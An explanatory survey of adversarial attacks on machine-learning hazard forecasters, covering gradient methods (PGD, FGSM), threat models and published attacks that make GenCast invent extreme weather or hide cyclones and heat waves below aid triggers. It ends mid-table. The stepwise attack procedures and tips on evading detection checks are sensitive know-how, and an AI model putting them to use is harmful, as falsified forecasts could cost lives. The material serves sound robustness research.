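# Adversarial examples against hazard-risk predictors, and adversarial training as a defence

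## What hazard-risk predictors do and what attacking one means

A hazard-risk predictor is a learned model that uses observations to estimate the probability, rate or severity of a dangerous event, such as a hurricane, a wildfire or a landmine explosion. Engineers fit the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to records of past events until its outputs are close to what happened, rather than writing its rules by hand. Governments and aid agencies use forecasts, some of which now come from learned models, to decide whom to warn and where to send money.

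An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give the output they want. Such an input can make a hazard-risk predictor produce a hurricane warning for a quiet week or a calm forecast before a real storm. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs and keep recomputing those inputs against the model as it learns.

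### From observation to action

A weather forecast starts with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. Satellites supply nearly 90% of them (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, 2025). The measurements contain errors and rarely fall on the regular grid that a forecasting model needs. Weather centres therefore use data assimilation, which merges the measurements with a short forecast into one gridded estimate of the weather, weighting the measurements and the forecast by their expected errors.

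The model computes the weather some hours ahead, uses the result as its new starting point, and repeats until it has covered several days. Because the starting estimate is uncertain, forecasting centres produce many slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) put a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts into operation in July 2025, beside its older physics-based system, and upgraded it to a second version in May 2026. Google's *WeatherNext* generates 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone and turns them into local maps of the probability of dangerous winds. The simplest risk score is the share of scenarios in which the hazard occurs, so if the storm comes ashore in 510 of 1,000 scenarios, the chance of landfall is 51%.

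The score is then compared with a threshold. *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar*, from the Anticipation Hub, describes two thresholds that the Malagasy Red Cross had set before the cyclone hit in February 2026. Preparations start when at least one of three forecasting centres, including ECMWF, gives a more than 50% chance of landfall within seven days. Full activation follows when the national weather service forecasts landfall in 48 to 72 hours with winds above 118 km/h. The Red Cross activated its plan on 9 February, and the storm made landfall on 11 February. Volunteers made 600 door-to-door visits and helped set up eight evacuation sites. The thresholds apply to forecasts from named centres, whatever kind of model produces them, so a learned model can be used without changing the rules.

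Agencies activated such arrangements 146 times in 54 countries during 2025 and released almost $120 million, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The money moves quickly because donors commit it beforehand. Every framework supported by CERF, the United Nations emergency fund, includes a trigger, a plan of action and pre-arranged financing (CERF, 2025).

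In many places, people still review a predictor's score before anyone acts on it. Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center blend several learned and physics-based models, interpret the results, and issue an update every six hours during an active hurricane.

### Four kinds of predictor

Extreme-weather forecasts are the most developed kind, and the cyclone chain above is typical of them.

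Wildfire detectors search camera images for smoke rather than flames because smoke shows earlier (*Panoramic AI Cameras Spot Wildfires in Remote Areas*, IEEE Climate Magazine, 2026). Such a detector draws a box around a suspicious patch of the image, then estimates the probability that the box contains smoke (Ide and Yang, *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, 2024). Clouds and fog look much like smoke at a distance, and training images of early-stage fires are scarce.

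Landmine risk maps help demining organisations choose where to look first. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) divides a region of Colombia into cells 500 metres square and estimates the risk in each from terrain, past mine incidents and signs of armed groups. Only 1.6% of the cells contained a mined area. The map supports the first stage of a survey, which relies on documents and interviews. Teams with detectors or animals then confirm or cancel the suspected areas, and clearance comes last. The risk score often determines how soon a team visits a field, so a falsely low score may mean that nobody visits it for years.

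Forecasts of violence rely largely on records of earlier clashes to estimate how likely fighting is in a country or district over the coming months, or how many people it will kill.

Researchers have attacked weather models and stress-tested smoke detectors. There is little direct evidence on landmine maps and violence forecasts, and much of the discussion of attacks on them is inferred from the work on weather models and smoke detectors.

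### What an attack consists of

Call the input x, a long list of numbers such as pixel values or gridded temperatures, and call the predictor's score f(x). The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, and the model computes f(x + δ) instead. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. An attacker who wants to hide a hazard tries to solve this problem:

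make f(x + δ) as small as possible, while size(δ) ≤ ε.

To invent a hazard, the attacker makes f(x + δ) as large as possible under the same limit.

How to measure the size of a change depends on the application. For a photograph, the budget might cap the change to each pixel. Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked a weather model, capped the standard deviation (the typical size) of the changes to each weather variable separately, and required the changes to average zero. They did this because weather centres screen for errors, so a change has to stay within the ordinary scatter of the measurements. A claim that a model is robust is meaningless unless it specifies a budget, because a large enough change will alter almost any model's output.

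To find a good perturbation, an attacker usually wants the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the score rises as each input number rises. If the slope for one pressure reading is −0.03, lowering the reading by one unit raises the score by about 0.03. The attacker nudges each input in the direction that moves the score the way they want, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, pulling the perturbation back inside the budget after each step. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD.

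Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) evaded detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that was added to its online archive in 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fooled image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". Attacks on simpler spam filters go back to 2004.

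Biggio and colleagues also explained why an attacker does better to push the score as far past the threshold as the budget permits. If the altered input lands only just on the wrong side, the defender can undo the attack by moving the threshold a little. This is one reason why attacks tend towards extreme outputs.

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. In the one Imgrund and colleagues chose, for example, the attacker may want to cause economic damage through false wind forecasts, panic over an invented storm, or deaths by concealing a real one. The attacker might be a saboteur, or a state that operates a weather satellite and slips small errors into its data. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model and can alter a small fraction of the values at each grid point. The threat model favours the attacker by assuming that the changes go straight into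 the assimilated grid, whereas a real satellite operator controls only the raw readings from which a weather centre computes that grid.

Complete knowledge of this sort is called white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without the model can still collect similar data, train a substitute model, and use it to compute the perturbation. For weather, the white-box assumption is realistic because Google has published the code and parameters of its cyclone models. However, if forecasters have blended one of these models with others, an attacker who knows that model completely still doesn't know everything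 that determines the public forecast.

Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack steers the output to a prediction the attacker chose, such as a hurricane over a particular city on Thursday, while an untargeted attack makes the output as wrong as possible.

### Noise, unfamiliar data and poisoning

Every sensor produces random noise, and models usually tolerate a good deal of it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

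A predictor can therefore pass a noise test and fail badly against an attacker. Some authors use the word "adversarial" for both kinds of test. Ide and Yang add random noise and pictures of clouds to camera images, which exposes real weaknesses in smoke detectors, but they don't search for the worst perturbation within a budget.

Data can shift without an adversary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a fish. This problem arises constantly with landmine maps, because developers train them on districts that deminers have already cleared and users apply them to districts that nobody has surveyed. The inputs are accurate but unlike the training data. Something similar happens if an armed group learns which places a map marks as dangerous and starts laying mines elsewhere. The group has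 changed its real behaviour without falsifying any data, so this is strategic adaptation rather than an adversarial example, and it calls for different remedies.

Poisoning inserts or alters training data so that the trained model is wrong, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input to the model. The same false report of a mine incident can poison a risk map's model if it arrives before training, and distorts an input if it arrives afterwards.

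### False alarms and concealed hazards

An attacker may want to cause a false alarm by raising a hazard-risk predictor's score when no danger is near, or to conceal a real danger by lowering the score. The table gives invented costs for a city threatened by a storm, in millions of dollars, with deaths and injuries converted into money. Evacuation costs 10. The storm does 120 of harm if people stay and 20 if they have left.

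| | Storm strikes | Storm misses |
|---|---|---|
| City evacuates | 30 | 10 |
| City stays | 120 | 0 |

A false alarm wastes 10, while concealing a storm loses 90, the difference between 120 and 30. Dulce Rubio and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for landmines, where a missed mine endangers lives and a false alarm misdirects scarce clearance teams. The table leaves out trust. If one false alarm persuades people to ignore the next warning, it can lead to as much loss as a concealed storm.

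These figures also determine the threshold. If the probability of a strike is p, evacuating costs 10 + 20p on average and staying costs 120p. The two are equal at p = 0.10, so the city should evacuate whenever the score exceeds 10%. An attacker can therefore reverse the decision with a small change to the forecast, such as lowering the score from 11% to 9%. If the storm then strikes, the city pays 120 instead of 30.

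Real forecasts do fall this close to the trigger. The UN World Food Programme's (WFP) *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique* reports that as Gezani moved towards Mozambique, the forecast was for sustained winds of 120 to 140 km/h, against a trigger of 119 km/h. In Madagascar, WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Madagascar* records a trigger of 166 km/h for the programme's own aid, while the Red Cross used 118 km/h for the same storm. A perturbation that stopped one agency from releasing aid might not have affected the other's decision.

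The two goals also differ in how long the deception must last. A false alarm has to last only until people start to act. Under the Red Cross plan in Madagascar, organisers can halt a distribution and return the goods to the warehouse if the forecast changes, but they do not do so once they have mobilised a community. Concealment may need to last only until the time to prepare has run out. Early forecasts showed Gezani weakening before landfall, and the forecast did not cross WFP's threshold until 9 February, the day before the storm arrived overnight. WFP got cash to 3,150 people in time, though it had been ready to assist up to 55,000, depending on how much warning it had. Ordinary forecast error caused that delay, but an attacker who delayed a warning by a day would exploit the same shortage of time.

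The invented costs also limit the expected harm from a small shift in the score. If 11% is an accurate estimate, evacuating costs 12.2 on average and staying costs 13.2, so tipping the decision towards staying adds only 1 to the expected cost. Small shifts change the decision only in borderline cases like this, where the two choices have nearly equal expected costs. To do serious damage on average, the attacker has to move the score a long way, for example by hiding a storm with a true probability of 60%, which adds 50 to the city's expected cost.

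The exception is an attacker who has information the model lacks. An armed group knows where it has buried its mines, whereas nobody can be certain where a hurricane will go. If the group lowers a borderline field's predicted risk below the threshold, it is choosing a field it knows is mined, so the average over all borderline fields no longer describes the harm.

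## Why a small change can produce an extreme prediction

A hazard-risk predictor combines many inputs into one score. If an attacker changes every input slightly, and each change pushes the score in the same direction, the small effects can add up to a large change in the score. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results.

### Many small changes in the same direction

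With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who adds δᵢ to each input changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose the budget lets each input move by at most ε. The attacker does best to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight:

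largest shift = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this formula. If the n weights have average size m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε.

Suppose a model has 100 standardised inputs (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and every weight has size 0.2. With a budget of ε = 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, an attacker can shift the score by up to 0.2 × 100 × 0.2 = 4. In logistic regression, the score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A risk of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and adding 4 gives 0.11, a risk of about 53%. The same budget could lower a 60% risk to 2.7%. The city in the earlier example evacuates at 10%, and an attacker needs a budget of only 0.085 to push a 2% risk over that threshold.

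Random errors of the same size change the prediction far less. If each of the 100 inputs moves up or down by 0.2 at random, each movement shifts the log-odds by 0.04 in either direction, and most of these shifts cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, so the predicted risk stays between 1.3% and 3% about seven times in ten.

With equal weights, an aligned change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one. That factor is 10 here, but weather models have many more inputs. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks FourCastNet, a learned weather model with a global grid of 721 × 1,440 points. For a single variable on that grid, √n is about 1,000.

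Models of how often something happens usually predict the logarithm of a rate, such as deaths per month in a district. So do many models of hazard functions, which give the chance per unit of time that an event occurs if it has not occurred yet. Adding 4 to this logarithm multiplies the rate by e⁴, or about 54.6, so a forecast of 2 deaths a month becomes 109. A rate has no upper limit, so extreme outputs are easier to produce than with a probability, which levels off as it nears 100%.

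### From fixed weights to gradients

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers. Each layer multiplies by weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. The commonest such function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so the whole network consists of a great many linear pieces. Near a given input x, the gradient g acts as the list of weights:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

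Goodfellow and colleagues turned this approximation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

The attack takes one gradient calculation, and for logistic regression it finds the worst possible perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In the full ten-digit task, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As they moved an image further along the attack direction, the network's internal scores kept changing almost linearly, and its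 predictions became very extreme.

The linear approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, because the input may cross into a piece of the network with different slopes. PGD deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as the fast gradient sign method in many steps. For a budget of ε per input it runs as follows:

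1. Start from the true input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective at the current point.
3. Move each input by a small step α in the direction that improves the objective.
4. Return any input that is now more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 50 or 100 times.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

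With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, an input of 1.00 can rise to 1.20 in four updates. A fifth would take it to 1.25, which is over the limit, so step 4 of the method brings it back to 1.20. If the slope changes sign along the way, the input reverses direction, which the one-step method cannot do.

Step 4 depends on how the attacker measures the budget. To meet the limits that Imgrund and colleagues set for each weather variable, an attacker can subtract the average from the perturbation and then scale it down.

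Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, although the perturbations were far apart. An attacker therefore has many different perturbations that do about equal damage, so learning to recognise one of them helps a defender little.

### Three objectives for a numerical forecast

A wind speed forecast can be wrong by any amount, whereas an image classifier is either right or wrong, so Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) distinguish three attack objectives in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. In the table, L is the loss, y the true value, y* a false value chosen by the attacker, and a and b the limits of a chosen range. The perturbation must always stay within the budget. The example is a cyclone with winds of 130 km/h and an aid programme that releases money at 119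 km/h, as in Mozambique.

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Result for the cyclone |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible | Any badly wrong speed, perhaps 20 or 400 km/h |
| Semi-targeted | The same, but keep f(x + δ) between a and b | The most wrong speed between 100 and 115 km/h |
| Targeted | Make L(f(x + δ), y*) as small as possible | A speed as close as possible to 112 km/h |

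An untargeted attack may produce a forecast odd enough for a forecaster to reject. A semi-targeted attack avoids this, since a forecast of 100 km/h looks like an ordinary storm that does not meet the trigger. To run this attack with PGD, Heinrich and colleagues subtract a large penalty from the objective whenever the output leaves the band. Their semi-targeted category also includes attacks that push a forecast as far as possible in one direction, which an attacker would use simply to hide or invent a hazard.

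An untargeted attack needs the true value y, which nobody knows before the event. The attacker can instead use the model's forecast for the unaltered input. With a squared-error loss, however, the gradient at that input is then zero because the error is zero, so PGD has to start from a random point nearby.

Steering an image classifier to a particular output is not much harder than just making it wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as the number of pixels increased.

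### Repeated forecasting steps

Many weather models start each step from the result of the last, so a perturbation to the starting state passes through the whole forecast, and some patterns of change grow on the way. If each six-hour step enlarges one such pattern by 20%, the pattern is 38 times its original size after five days, or 20 steps, and about 1,500 times after ten days.

An attacker who has the model can find the patterns that grow most. The slope of the final forecast with respect to the starting state is the product of the slopes of all the steps. Standard software for training neural networks can compute this product. The attacker can then run PGD, or a similar method, on the whole chain as if it were one deep network. Random noise, by contrast, spreads over all patterns, including many that shrink.

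Arif and colleagues cite a test in which FourCastNet's developers added random noise to the starting state and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original one. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, since individual forecasts can stray in opposite directions and still average out. Arif and colleagues instead optimised the perturbation to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. The forecast temperatures ended up closer to that false target than to the true 24-hour values. The first version of the attack did not limit the perturbation's size, so it shows that an attacker can steer the forecast, but not that a small change is enough.

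### Models without a useful gradient

Developers often use decision trees for data in tables, such as conflict records by district. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a field lies within 2 km of a road, and assigns one fixed score to all cases with the same answers. A small change to an input usually changes none of the answers, so the score stays the same, but when an answer does change, the score jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the input.

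Tree models can still be attacked. An attacker who holds a single tree can list every combination of answers reachable within the budget and choose the one with the most useful score. Models used in practice often add up hundreds of trees, which have too many combinations to list, so the attacker has to search. The simplest search, which Heinrich and colleagues use as a baseline, tries many random perturbations and keeps the most damaging. It needs only the model's outputs, but it is inefficient. In the 100-input example, the best of 1,000 random perturbations would typically raise a 2% risk to about 7%, whereas the aligned perturbation raises it to 53%. An attacker can do better by changing one input at a time and keeping each change that helps. This finds the best perturbation for the linear model in about 100 tries, but it can stall on trees because a single change may not cross any threshold.

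The other route is to run PGD on a substitute neural network and give the result to the target model. The attacker can train the substitute on the target's outputs. This attack works when the two models respond to the same patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave digits altered to fool a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that this happens because models trained on the same task learn similar weights.

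Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged the outputs of twelve networks and attacked only one of them, and the average was still wrong on 87.9% of the altered digits. The networks differed only in their random settings during training, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts that blend learned models with physics-based ones. None of these experiments involved decision trees either, so we can only infer how well an attack built on a substitute model would work against a tree-based landmine or violence predictor.

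### Why such inputs exist

The arithmetic shows how an attacker exploits a model's slopes, but not why training produces such large slopes in directions that people consider irrelevant. Researchers disagree about the reason, and they have tested their explanations almost entirely on images.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these extreme predictions to models being nearly linear. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but a linear model extrapolates confidently into regions with no training data. To support this explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a very non-linear network that responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for a linear classifier. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train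 deep versions went badly.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker's effect need not grow relative to it. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50. A linear classifier was no easier to fool, and the change needed per pixel stayed at roughly 0.16. They also built a set of images, half noise and half solid black or white, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because an attacker can change the classification only by visibly recolouring the solid half.

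The 100-input example shows why both sides are partly right. If the inputs vary independently, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across ordinary data, so an attack that adds 4 shifts them by two standard deviations. If the inputs all rise and fall together in the pattern of the weights, the standard deviation is 20, and the same attack is small compared with ordinary variation. Near-linearity is therefore dangerous when a model has weight on combinations of inputs that hardly vary in real data. Tanay and Griffin similarly argue that a classifier's boundary can tilt along such directions until it lies very near the data, without any loss of accuracy. A purely linear account also has difficulty explaining why Mądry and colleagues found that the strongest perturbations lined up less and less with the original gradient as the budget grew.

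Another explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If every side of a cube shrinks by 1%, a three-dimensional cube keeps 97% of its volume, but a 1,000-dimensional cube keeps only 0.004%. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region therefore lies close to its edge. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for one artificial dataset that if a model has even a small error rate, inputs are on average close to one it gets wrong. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives a similar result for a wider range of data, whatever the shape of the boundary between classes.

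These theorems assume that the data are spread fairly smoothly through the space, but photographs aren't spread that way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that each class filled a rapidly shrinking share of the space as the number of pixels rose. With realistic figures, the theorem's lower limit on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero, so it guaranteed nothing. Yet across 192 networks, attacks needed smaller changes at higher resolution, and for one network the average squared change per pixel fell tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels a side. The number of inputs clearly matters for deep networks, for reasons the theorems don't explain.

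A small change may be able to produce an extreme prediction because real data occupy so little of the input space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that when data lie on a thin surface, an attacker can move an input off it in many directions, into regions where training has taught the model little. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the images a standard network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of that class varied in about 20 at most. Nearly every image is therefore close to one that the network would assign to that class. Among 18 networks, those with fewer such dimensions resisted attacks better, although this is a correlation. Models that use weather grids may have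 the same weakness, since physics ties winds to pressures and most combinations of values never occur.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that ordinary training uses any pattern that helps, including patterns that really do predict the answer but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered photographs slightly until a network assigned them to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled them with that class, so a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. If the same is true of hazard-risk predictors, a model made to ignore fragile patterns will lose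 some forecasting skill.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and later work has found some. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether a perturbation that fooled one network also affected four others trained in the same way. If it hardly affected them, it had exploited a quirk of that one network rather than a pattern in the data. When perturbations were limited to 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of successful attacks exploited such quirks, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Fragile patterns in the data thus account for most attacks except the smallest. Researchers also dispute whether those patterns are real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they lose most of their usefulness under other training methods.

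A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them, so the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025) calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps alone, and PGD found almost the same perturbations. Overlap was enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks could also be vulnerable without it. Elimadi (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026) argues that adversarial training reduces overlap by making a network drop fragile features, which leaves it fewer to represent. Gorton and Lewis (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025) could vary the overlap directly only in artificial networks. In a full-sized image classifier,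 they found signs that adversarial training reduces overlap, but they had no way to test whether overlap causes the vulnerability.

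## Attacks shown on weather and wildfire models

The most detailed attack on a hazard-risk predictor targets GenCast, a Google weather model. Imgrund and colleagues first made it forecast extreme weather that did not occur, then made it miss real disasters. They used the white-box threat model described earlier, in which the attacker adds a little noise to the assimilated weather grid.

### Computing a gradient through GenCast

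GenCast is a diffusion model. It takes the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, starts from a grid of random noise, and removes the noise in about 40 steps to produce a forecast for 12 hours ahead. It then uses that forecast as input to predict the following 12 hours. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast, which is how GenCast produces an ensemble.

This design makes the model harder to attack. A two-day forecast takes four rounds of 40 steps, and backpropagating the exact gradient through all 160 requires too much computation. The forecast also depends on random noise, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with another.

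Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps of each round with two. They pick one noise level at random from the noisier half of the range and another from the less noisy half. The model starts from noise at the first level, reduces it to the second, and then removes the rest. A two-day forecast now takes eight steps, and an attacker can compute its gradient. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Express the goal as a single number. For a false storm over London, this could be the lowest wind speed in the grid cells around the city, which the attacker wants to make as high as possible.
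2. Run the shortened forecast with fresh random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the goal with respect to both input grids.
4. Combine it with the gradients from earlier rounds, so that one unusual draw of noise has less influence, and change the inputs accordingly.
5. Bring the perturbation back within the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 50 rounds, taking smaller steps towards the end.

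Because every round uses new noise, the perturbation has to work for many draws of it. Earlier attacks on diffusion models approximated the process with a single noise level. Imgrund and colleagues tested two of these, one designed for image generators and one for robots. Within the same budget, neither attack produced an extreme forecast of wind or rain, and only the one designed for robots produced an extreme forecast of temperature.

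### False extremes in 100 cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each site, they chose a random time in 2022 and altered the weather grids from two days before. The grids came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and each had 65,160 points and over five million values. The researchers measured the effect using the median of five GenCast forecasts.

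Weather counted as "extreme" if it departed far enough from the seasonal norm. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the largest departure in each year, calculated for each place and then averaged over the globe. At a typical place, a departure this large occurs in about one year in a hundred. Since the same threshold applies everywhere, it may be easier to reach in a city with changeable weather.

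The table gives averages over the sites. The last column comes from a smaller test on 200 attacks, in which Imgrund and colleagues put the single noise level back into their own method.

| Forecast | Added noise needed for an extreme | Shift with 0.25% added noise | Share of the shift left with a single noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) | 59% |
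| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 72% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 34% |

These shifts are large enough to trigger the aid programmes described earlier. Adding the wind shift to a breeze of 10 km/h would give a speed above 119 km/h, the threshold for releasing money in Mozambique. If the median of five forecasts crosses a threshold, at least three of the five do, which would also satisfy a rule that requires a probability above 50%.

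Sites far from the equator needed somewhat more noise. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid's points are denser towards the poles than near the equator. Even the most resistant areas needed less noise than the 0.25% limit.

### What the percentages measure

The experiments altered every point on the grid by a very small amount, at two successive times. According to the paper's abstract, however, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which sounds like one reading in a thousand. The percentages are the size of the added noise relative to the background error, the typical gap between the short forecast used in data assimilation and the final weather estimate.

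The link to a single satellite is a rough estimate. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, Imgrund and colleagues allowed the attacker only a quarter of that. They did not run altered satellite readings through a data assimilation system to check the effect.

The limit is also ambiguous. The paper limits "the increase in noise" to 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation, which could refer to the size of the perturbation itself or to the rise in total noise. Suppose the standard deviation for temperature is 1 °C. Under the first reading, the perturbation typically changes a temperature by at most 0.0025 °C. Under the second, the typical change can be about 0.07 °C, because the variances of independent errors add and √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07.

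The second reading fits the paper's detection test better. A check on the total noise detected 46% of the temperature attacks made with the older robot method, although that method stayed within the limit on average. Under the first reading, the attacks would have raised the total noise by only about three parts in a million, which such a check could hardly detect. The perturbations are small under either reading, but their size is uncertain by a factor of almost 30.

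### Hiding real disasters

To test whether an attack could hide a disaster from the forecast, Imgrund and colleagues took three historical disasters that GenCast had forecast correctly. They altered the weather grids from two and a half days before each peak, with the same 0.25% limit.

The attack removed all the heavy rain from the target region's forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. In the forecasts for the intermediate hours, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land, so a forecaster who checked how it developed would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

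The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less controlled. Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the forecast heat also disappeared from neighbouring regions. Around the North Sea, the forecast temperature fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which is implausible in a summer heat wave. They had designed the attack to make the temperature as low as possible, and suggest that an attacker could avoid the problem by targeting a specific temperature instead.

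An attack on a forecast of Hurricane Katrina (2005) lowered the predicted wind at the true landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another place. The predicted track moved to the new site. The attack targeted only wind, but the point of lowest pressure moved with it, so the false storm was consistent in at least two variables.

These three chosen cases, each with one forecast map or track, show that concealment is possible but not how often it succeeds. They also don't show whether the attack exploits a fault in GenCast or a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) draws this distinction. It also uses GenCast to look for small changes that alter a rain forecast, but aims for changes that could physically occur in the atmosphere rather than ones that exploit quirks of the model.

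### Changing the forecast for one city

The effects of the heat wave attack spread well beyond its target. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to change the forecast in one place while leaving it alone elsewhere, and to preserve the natural patterns in the altered input. Temperatures are usually similar in neighbouring places and on successive days, and changes made cell by cell can weaken these correlations enough to reveal the attack.

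FABLE therefore changes the data through a wavelet transform, which separates averages from differences. Two neighbouring values a and b become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For temperatures of 20 and 22 °C, these are 29.7 and −1.4. If the attacker raises the −1.4 by 0.1, the first temperature rises by 0.07 °C and the second falls by the same amount, so their average stays the same.

FABLE converts each block of eight neighbouring values, across time, latitude and longitude, into one average and seven differences. It leaves the average alone and penalises changes to the differences, with the lightest penalty on the finest detail. Deng and colleagues prove that, for typical data, the worst-case damage to the correlations from changing the differences is no greater than from changing the averages by the same amount.

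The FABLE attack was tested on two models. One, CLCRN, forecasts for 1,320 locations in North America. The other was a version of FourCastNet retrained for the study to forecast a single variable on a coarse global grid of 2,048 cells. A typical task was to shift the temperature forecast for one city by 9 to 10 °C. For rain, the task was to turn an ordinary forecast into one in the top 5%, or the reverse. Each North American test consisted of 4,800 attacks, and each global test consisted of 3,000.

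The table compares FABLE with ALA, an earlier gradient attack on renewable energy forecasts, which Deng and colleagues adapted to the same task. All figures are in standard deviations of the data, and lower values are better for the attacker. The errors are totals over the forecast, and the input change is an average per value.

| Forecast | Error at the target (FABLE / ALA) | Error elsewhere (FABLE / ALA) | Input change (FABLE / ALA) |
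|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.37 / 0.36 | 1.3 / 2.4 | 0.014 / 0.015 |
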